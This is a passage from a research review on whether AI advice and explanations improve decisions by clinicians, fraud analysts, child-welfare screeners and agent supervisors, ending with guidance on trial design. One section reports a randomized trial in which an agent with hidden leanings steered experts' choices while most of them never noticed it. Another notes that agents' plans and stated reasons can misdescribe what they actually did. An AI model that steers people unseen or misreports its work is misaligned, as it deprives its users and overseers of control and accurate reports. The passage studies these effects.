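Specialists may need such help less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a chest X-ray study whose findings suggest that physicians in internal and emergency medicine would benefit most from such software. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's prediction, and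 to 14.3 when they also saw comparisons with prototypical images. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and the effect varied between clinicians, some of whom did worse with the explanation than without it.

### Good advice that physicians reject

Online participants often follow bad advice, but professionals also tend to ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart traces. The professionals made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised accuracy by only two points on average, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

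In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

The second mistake matters because a radiologist and a model often rely on the same shadow. Suppose disease and health are initially equally likely, and the radiologist and the model each put the risk at 80%. If they used unrelated evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a risk of 94%. If they both relied on the same shadow in the same way, the risk is still about 80%. A heatmap could in principle show the radiologist which case applies, but the experiment did not test this.

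Unlike the AI's predictions, contextual information about patients consistently helped these radiologists. When users discount a model that is already accurate, giving them more information about the patient may help them more than giving them more information about the model.

### Written explanations for physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations across levels of expertise. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, listing up to three possibilities. Each physician was assigned to see a prediction with the model's confidence, or the same prediction with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation by a language model. A separate group of 623 laypeople did an easier task, telling melanoma from harmless moles.

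Physicians improved most with the plain prediction, which raised the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the version with a written explanation. The difference of 8.1 points could easily be chance (the interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the plain prediction to 4.4 points against it). The trial found no detectable gain in accuracy from adding written explanations, but the popular conclusion that physicians do best without them, as in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), is too strong.

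Written explanations changed laypeople's accuracy the most, raising it by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The plain prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 points in the same cases.

Wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues infer that expertise protected them. But physicians working alone put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her accuracy would not have dropped.

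The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task, which holds the difficulty constant. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But that description would also fit someone who ignored the AI and got the hard cases wrong. Counting how often people adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure overreliance more directly.

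Physicians also often failed to use the AI's correct advice. On the four main diseases in the trial, the AI was right in about 80% of cases. Physicians using it put the correct diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases and included it among their three possibilities in about 60%, so they would have done far better by copying the AI's answer.

Written explanations may still have helped physicians judge their own reliability. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better with a written explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This matters if physicians refer the cases they are unsure about to a specialist. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu said that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. The closer link between confidence and accuracy is the main evidence that the explanation added anything for the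 experts.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice first. By the final round, however, physicians were about equally accurate in either order. The trial therefore gives limited support to having physicians make their own diagnosis before they see the advice.

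The form of a written explanation may matter as much as its presence. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians made the best diagnoses when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of alternative diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though they are familiar with that format. Lim and colleagues' participants also found errors most reliably in plain steps. A list of alternatives may only make a wrong answer look carefully considered, while steps give the reader something to check.

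Good prose can make both correct and incorrect advice more convincing to professionals too. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which better rationales led readers to accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely too much on incorrect advice. The researchers suggest that expertise offers some protection, but the study had only ten readers.

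Explanations have improved dermatologists' confidence and trust more clearly than their diagnostic accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, text and marked regions raised both confidence and trust compared with conventional AI. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between kinds of explanation, and they cite a study by Chanda and colleagues as finding the same. However, an eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reported better accuracy, so it remains unclear whether explanations from this kind of system improve diagnoses.

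### Fraud analysts and the cost of an error

Two experiments with fraud analysts reached different conclusions about the same three explanation techniques. In the first, *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had analysts judge real online purchases already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. The analysts saw the purchase data alone, the data with a model's score, or the data and score with an explanation by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which traces how each split in a decision tree changed its prediction.

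Analysts were more accurate with any of the three explanations than with the score alone, but they were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. The results therefore supported adding explanations only if a company had already decided to show analysts the score.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought the set-up closer to the analysts' real work. Among other changes, they measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, because a fraud department cares about money as well as the number of mistakes. None of the three explanations improved decisions compared with the score alone, according to Chen and Talwalkar's (2023) summary in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*

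Whether an explanation appears to help fraud analysts can depend on whether evaluators measure accuracy or revenue. Suppose an analyst would approve one fraudulent purchase of $2,000 without the explanation, but with it would instead decline five genuine purchases of $40 each. She would make five times as many mistakes, but the purchases she got wrong would be worth $200 in total instead of $2,000.

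The two experiments also show that a field's evidence can be thin even when it comes from testing real users on real data. Both relied on very few analysts, who took part between their normal duties. The later experiment found no evidence of a benefit, but with so few participants it could have missed a small one. It shows more securely that the earlier gain did not recur under a more realistic design.

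Chen and Talwalkar draw a practical conclusion from this study and a related one on matching submitted papers with reviewers. Explanations of the matching model made participants more confident but worsened their decisions, while highlighting phrases shared by the paper and a reviewer's profile led to better decisions. Those highlights describe the task rather than the model. A fraud analyst might similarly gain more from seeing a customer's usual spending than from SHAP values. However, the matching study used stand-ins for the real decision makers, so this approach still needs testing in real workplaces.

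### Choices with no single right answer

Many professional decisions have several defensible answers. For example, an analyst can reasonably measure the success of a farming programme by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a randomized trial of what happens when an AI agent prefers one of the options. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

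For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to estimate the effects of a policy or treatment. The participants analysed the effect of a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommended whether to expand or end it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8 (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

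The task involved four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. For each, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. One decision was whether to adjust for differences between farms or to use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over time (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

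On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. This result is persuasive because a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. Each option was favoured for about half of the participants, so the analysts' own preferences cancel out. If the agent had always favoured the more popular method, the agreement could have reflected those preferences.

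| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommendation that conflicts with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching from a side already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The first row shows the 86% as a difference of 72 points. Participants chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative.

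The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the analysis behind it. In an exploratory check, the randomly assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who resists the agent's final advice may therefore have already accepted the choices that lead to it.

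Participants' accounts did not reveal this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Some of that repetition would have occurred anyway, since someone who chose yield per hectare unprompted would probably cite similar advantages. People who left out the agent were also not being dishonest if they thought the question was about why the option was good. Even so, a manager who relied on written justifications to learn how much AI had shaped an analysis would have learned very little.

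None of this counts as overreliance, because nobody can classify advice as wrong when both options are defensible. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that the standard definitions assume a known right answer. Guo and colleagues' behavioural value also can't be calculated here without a measure of which choice was better. The trial measures influence, and whether that influence is harmful depends on other things, such as whether the agent's priorities match those of the person or client the analyst works for.

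Analyses could also become more alike if analysts used agents that lean the same way. If analysts otherwise split evenly and independently on each of the four choices, about 6% would make any particular set of four. If they all used an agent with the same leans and followed each lean 86% of the time, about 55% would make all four choices it favours. Readers might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

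Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts keep the important decisions when they delegate work. The trial is good evidence against that assumption for an hour's work for an invented client. Analysts whose reputations depended on the result might have argued more. KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on that.

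The trial cannshow how much the agent's explanations contributed, because every agent argued for its preferred option and no group had an agent that proceeded with that option without arguing for it. Participants may have found the arguments convincing, or accepted the agent's choice because it was doing the work and choosing differently would have taken effort.

### Child-welfare screeners and data scientists

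Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A call screener listens to the report, looks up the family's records and sees a risk score from 1 to 20. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed the people who do this work.

The screeners had information that was missing from the model's administrative records, because they heard the caller and could ask about the circumstances. A screener might suspect, for example, that a caller in a custody dispute was exaggerating, whereas the model's data would show only one more report about the family. A trial that gives people and the model the same data removes this advantage.

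The model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, while screeners were concerned with whether the child was safe now. Even an accurate long-term prediction can be a poor guide to immediate danger. A technically faithful explanation of the score would not fix this, but stating plainly what the score predicts might keep people from reading it as a measure of current danger.

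The county gave screeners little information about how the model reached its scores, so they developed their own theories by comparing scores across cases. Organisational pressure also influenced their decisions. Some high scores required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to an exception, and workers worried about disagreeing with the tool too often, so following the score is not evidence that they trusted it.

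Expert users can also misread explanations that they asked for. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who use explanations to check models before anyone relies on them. The researchers held six interviews about common problems in this work. They then watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a generalized additive model on a dataset planted with similar problems, and surveyed another 197.

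One planted problem was that some people's ages had been replaced with the average, 38, which made the model behave oddly around that age. A chart of the model's response to age could reveal the fault, but many participants took the charts at face value or thought of reasons why an odd pattern might make sense. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

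The generalized additive model was itself readable, so unfaithful explanations were not the only cause of the confusion. Simulations by Chen, Johnson and colleagues suggest that such explanations contain enough information to detect averaged ages, but people with professional training in data often failed to find it.

Workplace research also shows that professionals have needs that have little to do with explanation. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed radiologists about an AI tool for head scans. The radiologists cared about false alarms, delay and fit with their workflow as well as interpretability. Delay matters because even a clear annotation is of little use if it arrives after the radiologist has sent her report.

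### People who supervise AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face a larger version of the same problem. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and often the only explanation available while it works is its trace, a running record of its reasoning and actions.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company, almost all of whom used AI agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched an agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, and one person stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most could not understand the agents' traces. One participant, who could not evaluate what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it."

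In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), seventeen experienced software developers said they rarely watched agents at work, and most looked at the agents' reasoning only when something prompted them. Instead, they limited what an agent could do, agreed a plan with it beforehand and reviewed the code afterwards. They also divided large tasks into small ones, which made the results easier to check.

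The two groups may differ because they do different kinds of work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers had little reason to watch because their tasks were small and quick. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, for which a quick look at the result may no longer be enough.

Developers often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A plan is easy to read, but the agent writes it before starting. If the agent then meets an obstacle and does something else, the plan describes steps the agent never took. Developers also knew that an agent's stated reasons could be wrong. One estimated that this happened about 10% of the time and complained that the agent sounded confident even when it was wrong.

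Such shortcuts make sense when review takes a lot of effort. Agents produce a great deal of code, developers understand it less well than code they have written themselves, and they may have to reread all of it after every correction. Developers also took more care when the consequences were greater. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. A trial with only one kind of task would not show this difference.

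As an alternative to the raw trace, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that highlights decisions the agent has made without asking the user. In a test with 16 participants, Sidecar helped them notice what they had failed to specify in their instructions and made them feel more involved in the work. It also increased their mental workload, since they had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to what the agent was doing. The test did not establish whether they caught more errors.

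### Why observation cannot isolate an explanation's effect

Workplaces usually give everyone a new tool at about the same time, often with training and new rules. If screeners started rejecting more scores after the county added explanations, the cause could be the explanations, the training or a change in the kinds of calls they received.

People also choose when to read an explanation. Suppose a developer opens the trace for 10 of 100 tasks because something looks odd, and 4 of those 10 contain a serious error, compared with 5 of the other 90. Errors are about seven times as common in the tasks where she read the trace, but only because she read it when she already suspected trouble.

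Researchers cannot rely on interviews to find out what influenced people's decisions. In Anthropic's trial, the coin flips revealed a large influence that 85% of participants never mentioned. A researcher who had only interviewed those analysts might have concluded that the agent wrote the code and the analysts made the decisions.

For a time, a technical fault caused Allegheny County's tool to show some screeners incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had no explanation of the score, so they must have relied on the records, the call and their own experience. This is rare evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors in decisions about real families, but it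 cannot show whether an explanation would have helped them catch more.

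## What the pooled experiments show

In the experiments described so far, heatmaps helped factory workers find defects but did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, and written explanations helped with some tasks but not others. A meta-analysis averages such results. Researchers search for every experiment that meets set criteria, convert the results to a common scale, and give more weight to the more precise ones.

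### A common scale

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct diagnoses or the time a task takes. Hedges' g puts them on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores:

g = (average performance with help − average performance without help) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

A small correction keeps experiments with few participants from exaggerating the difference. If physicians get 70% of cases right alone and 75% with AI, and the standard deviation among physicians is 10 points, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same improvement would give a g of 1.0, so g is only a rough guide to how much patients would benefit.

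The result also depends on the comparison. Augmentation compares people using AI with people working alone, while synergy compares them with whichever is better alone, the people or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with two tasks from an earlier experiment:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people | Gain over the better of the two |
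|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. A hospital where a physician must make the final decision can benefit from augmentation alone. A hospital that could also let the AI decide would need to know whether there was synergy.

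### Average augmentation and synergy

The 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which used non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models. An effect size is the result of one comparison, and one experiment can produce several. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

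| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Average synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The synergy result for generative AI is less certain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changes the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20.

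Average synergy depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. In the 2024 data, it was 0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Synergy also varied by type of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions, which supplied 91% of the effect sizes, and 0.19 for creating things such as text or images, although the 0.19 could be due to chance.

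The averages are also poor predictions for any particular workplace. In both meta-analyses, more than 92% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The variance published in 2024 implies that about 95% of true augmentation effects lie between roughly −0.6 and 1.9, which ranges from considerable harm to very large benefit.

The estimates of average augmentation may be too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating the number of missing experiments found none in *AutoAnalysis*, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not consider this conclusive.

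*AutoAnalysis* has a further source of error, because AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did an AI model from a different company. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, though a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting 5% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger audits, including of how the agents classified each experiment. Experiments on explanations could be hard to classify, because a chatbot often gives reasons as part of an ordinary answer.

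### Experiments with and without explanations

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found almost no difference between results with and without explanations:

| | Effect sizes | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| AI without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

They suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and how people and AI divide the work. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit from explanations.

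*AutoAnalysis* found greater augmentation when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but reported no corresponding difference for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the results as exploratory. Chance is still not the most likely explanation, because a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a strict correction for 25 tests.

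The findings may differ because the explanations changed. Earlier systems often highlighted words or parts of an image that people could already see. A language model can add a fact or argument that is new to the reader, so its explanations could help more. But experiments on written explanations have had mixed results. The explanations helped students with logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, but did not detectably improve physicians' diagnoses of skin conditions in Xu and colleagues' trial.

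Written explanations may also help by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations led people to accept more advice but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Their performance improved because the AI was right 75% of the time.

The difference could also arise if explanations had no effect. *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation where the AI was better than people, and the AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks. Suppose AI improves performance by 0.7 on decision tasks and 0.4 on creative tasks, with or without explanations. If decision tasks supply 80% of the results with explanations and 40% of those without, average augmentation will be 0.64 with explanations and 0.52 without. Experiments with explanations would look more successful only because more of their results came from decision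 tasks.

### Comparing explained and unexplained advice directly

A better test compares people who see the AI's advice and an explanation with people in the same experiment who see only the advice. Guo and colleagues call the difference in their accuracy the behavioural value of the explanation. Two meta-analyses have pooled such differences: *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026).

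| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| AI with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone as the adviser | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Participants in the second comparison | 999 | 7,706 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice, and explanations add little on average. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 raises accuracy by 0.9 points, or about one extra correct decision in 110.

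An effect this small also helps explain why individual experiments disagree. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 people in each group, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the margin of error is about ±0.28, so one experiment could find a moderate benefit and another a moderate harm even if the true effect were the same in both.

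Weak experiments may have inflated even this small average. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the experiment began. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer statistically significant.

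The two meta-analyses treat an AI's stated confidence differently. Schemmer and colleagues count it as an explanation, whereas in Haag some of the people who received advice without an explanation also saw the AI's confidence. Haag's figure is therefore closer to what a heatmap or similar explanation adds, although others in that comparison group saw only the prediction.

No type of explanation clearly did better than the others in Haag's data. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and the differences could be due to chance. Haag argues that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. This is plausible given the experiments with mazes and fraud analysts, but Haag did not measure fit in the meta-analysis.

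The effects of explanations varied less than the effects of AI as a whole. When Haag removed five unusual results, the share of variation due to real differences between studies fell from 50% to 15%, but the average effect barely changed, at 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with a similar small benefit.

These results do not contradict *AutoAnalysis*. Haag included only classification tasks and three types of explanation, none of them free-form prose written by a language model, and Schemmer and colleagues finished their search in early 2022. Written explanations might help more, but showing this would require pooling experiments that compare the same language model's advice with and without such explanations.

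Reviews that count successful studies can give a more favourable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance with explainable AI. Most of these studies compared clinicians' performance before and after they received help. In one, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heatmaps. In such a comparison, the benefit of the AI's advice is counted as a benefit of the explanation. Counting successes also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one.

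### Whether feedback makes explanations more useful

Experiments may underestimate the benefit of explanations if participants never learn whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included groups that received such feedback.

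Among results with explanations, average synergy was 0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a participant might discover that the AI is usually wrong when its heatmap highlights the edge of the image.

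The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback. The experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other characteristics one at a time. Everyone in their main comparison had explanations, so the difference it found is associated with feedback and does not show that the explanations themselves helped.

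Even if feedback makes explanations more useful, many professionals would get too little of it. For example, a physician who decides against a biopsy because of a persuasive heatmap may learn that she missed a cancer only if the patient later returns with symptoms.

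## How to design an evaluation around a decision

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that recommends for or against a biopsy and explains each recommendation with a heatmap. The managers want to know whether physicians decide better when they see the heatmap. A researcher can test this on archived cases without putting patients at risk.

### The decision and its errors

A physician deciding whether to order a biopsy can miss a cancer or order an unnecessary biopsy, and the researcher has to decide in advance how much worse the first error is. The 2% risk threshold for biopsy in breast cancer screening implies that missing one cancer is as bad as ordering 49 unnecessary biopsies. If a biopsy is only just worthwhile at that threshold, then among 100 patients with a 2% risk, finding 2 cancers just makes up for 98 unnecessary biopsies.

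With these weights, an explanation can help even if it makes physicians less accurate. Suppose the heatmap leads physicians to find one more cancer among 1,000 patients and order 30 more unnecessary biopsies. They make 29 more errors overall, but total harm falls by the equivalent of 19 unnecessary biopsies.

The cases need known diagnoses. For patients who never had a biopsy, the researcher can check later records, since someone still free of cancer after a few years probably did not have it at the time.

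The researcher then measures how well physicians do without the model and how well the model does alone, on the same cases. The developer's published accuracy is no substitute, because it comes from other patients. Comparing the joint results with these two baselines shows whether the physicians and the model achieve synergy or only augmentation. The baselines also show whether the model is much more accurate than the physicians, in which case merely persuading physicians to follow it would improve the results.

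A value-of-information calculation shows how much the physicians could still gain. If the gain is a point or two, the hospital can avoid paying for the trial.

### Three versions of the advice

The researcher randomly assigns physicians to see the recommendation alone, with its heatmap, or with a meaningless heatmap that looks the same. The meaningless heatmap serves as a placebo. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) describe an experiment in which people asked others to let them use a photocopier first. When the request was small, an empty reason worked about as well as a real one.

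A researcher can make a meaningless heatmap by borrowing one from another patient who received the same recommendation. This preserves the colours and the size of the highlighted areas. The researcher should reject borrowed heatmaps that highlight the background of the image, because physicians who noticed the mistake might trust the model less than they would with no heatmap.

These invented results, for 100 decisions in each group, show what the third group adds:

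| What physicians saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 62 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 70 |
| With a meaningless heatmap | 66 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 73 |
| With the real heatmap | 68 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 75 |

The real heatmap produced a behavioural benefit of five points, but a meaningless heatmap produced three of those points. Most of the benefit came from persuasion, as with Lai and Tan's random heatmaps. Neither heatmap helped physicians catch the model's errors.

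A fourth group could see something simpler, such as the model's confidence, because a hospital would want to know if a single number worked better than the heatmap. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024), 139 people judged whether image classifiers had labelled photographs correctly. They saw the photograph, the true label and one kind of explanation, but not the classifier's answer, which was right half the time. People judged 69.8% of cases correctly with confidence scores and 60.3% with GradCAM, the best of five kinds of heatmap. Unlike these participants, a physician doesn't know the true answer, so the result may not carry over to biopsies.

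The researcher also has to decide whether physicians record their own judgement before they see the advice. Recording it first shows exactly when the advice changed a physician's mind, but it can change how physicians use the advice. The trial should follow whichever order the hospital plans to use.

### How many physicians to recruit

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions in each group is:

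n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.75, n is 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250.

Decisions by the same physician are not independent, because a skilled physician tends to get most of her cases right. If each physician makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. That gives about 3,600 decisions, or 180 physicians, per group. Three groups would need about 540 physicians, more than the 457 clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' large trial of biased models.

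| Difference to detect | Decisions per physician | Physicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 20 | about 180 |
| 70% to 75% | 40 | about 150 |
| 70% to 73% | 20 | about 510 |
| 73% to 75% | 20 | about 1,090 |

Doubling each physician's workload reduces the number needed by only about 30 per group. The last row shows the difference between the real and meaningless heatmaps in the invented results. A researcher therefore needs fairly few physicians to show that a heatmap helps, but could need six times as many to show that its content helps.

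Having every physician work under every condition requires far fewer physicians, because differences in skill then cancel out. If the heatmap helps everyone equally, a study with about 56 physicians, each judging 20 cases per condition, could detect the rise from 70% to 75%. But one condition can affect the next. Physicians who have learned from real heatmaps where the model tends to go wrong will still know this when the heatmaps are removed, and those who have seen meaningless heatmaps may ignore the real ones.

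These figures give both kinds of error equal weight. A trial that gave one missed cancer the same weight as 49 unnecessary biopsies would usually need many more cases, because its result would depend on a small number of missed cancers.

### Enough wrong advice, and the time it takes

An evaluation can measure overreliance only when the model's advice is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, each physician sees 4 wrong recommendations in 20, and 180 physicians see 720 in total. With the same correlation of 0.1, that is enough to detect a change in overreliance of about 8 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the physicians would see only 180 wrong recommendations, and the smallest detectable change would be about 15 points.

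The researcher can show physicians more of the model's errors than they would normally meet, but too many would make them distrust the model. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports that participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, chose an 80% accuracy rate for a sample experiment on intensive care because a lower rate might bias people against the AI.

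The errors should be ones the model really made, and different physicians should see different ones. Otherwise, a single heatmap with an obvious flaw could determine the result.

The researcher also records how long each decision takes. If a heatmap adds 30 seconds to each case, a physician who reads 100 cases a day loses 50 minutes that she could have spent rechecking the difficult ones.

### What participants have to know

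The central argument of Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, is that a study cannot show that people decided badly unless they learned enough about the decision problem for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. They define a decision problem much as Guo and colleagues do, but with a scoring rule in place of the utilities.

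Hullman and colleagues applied this test to 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Thirty-nine of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

The share of patients who have cancer is easy to overlook. Suppose 40% of the trial's patients have it, compared with 1% of the patients a physician usually sees. She notices a shadow that is ten times as common in patients with cancer as in those without. In the trial, the shadow raises the risk of cancer to 87%, but in her own clinic it would raise it only to 9%. If biopsies in the trial are worthwhile above a risk of 50% and nobody has told her about the 40%, she may sensibly decline one and appear to have made a mistake.

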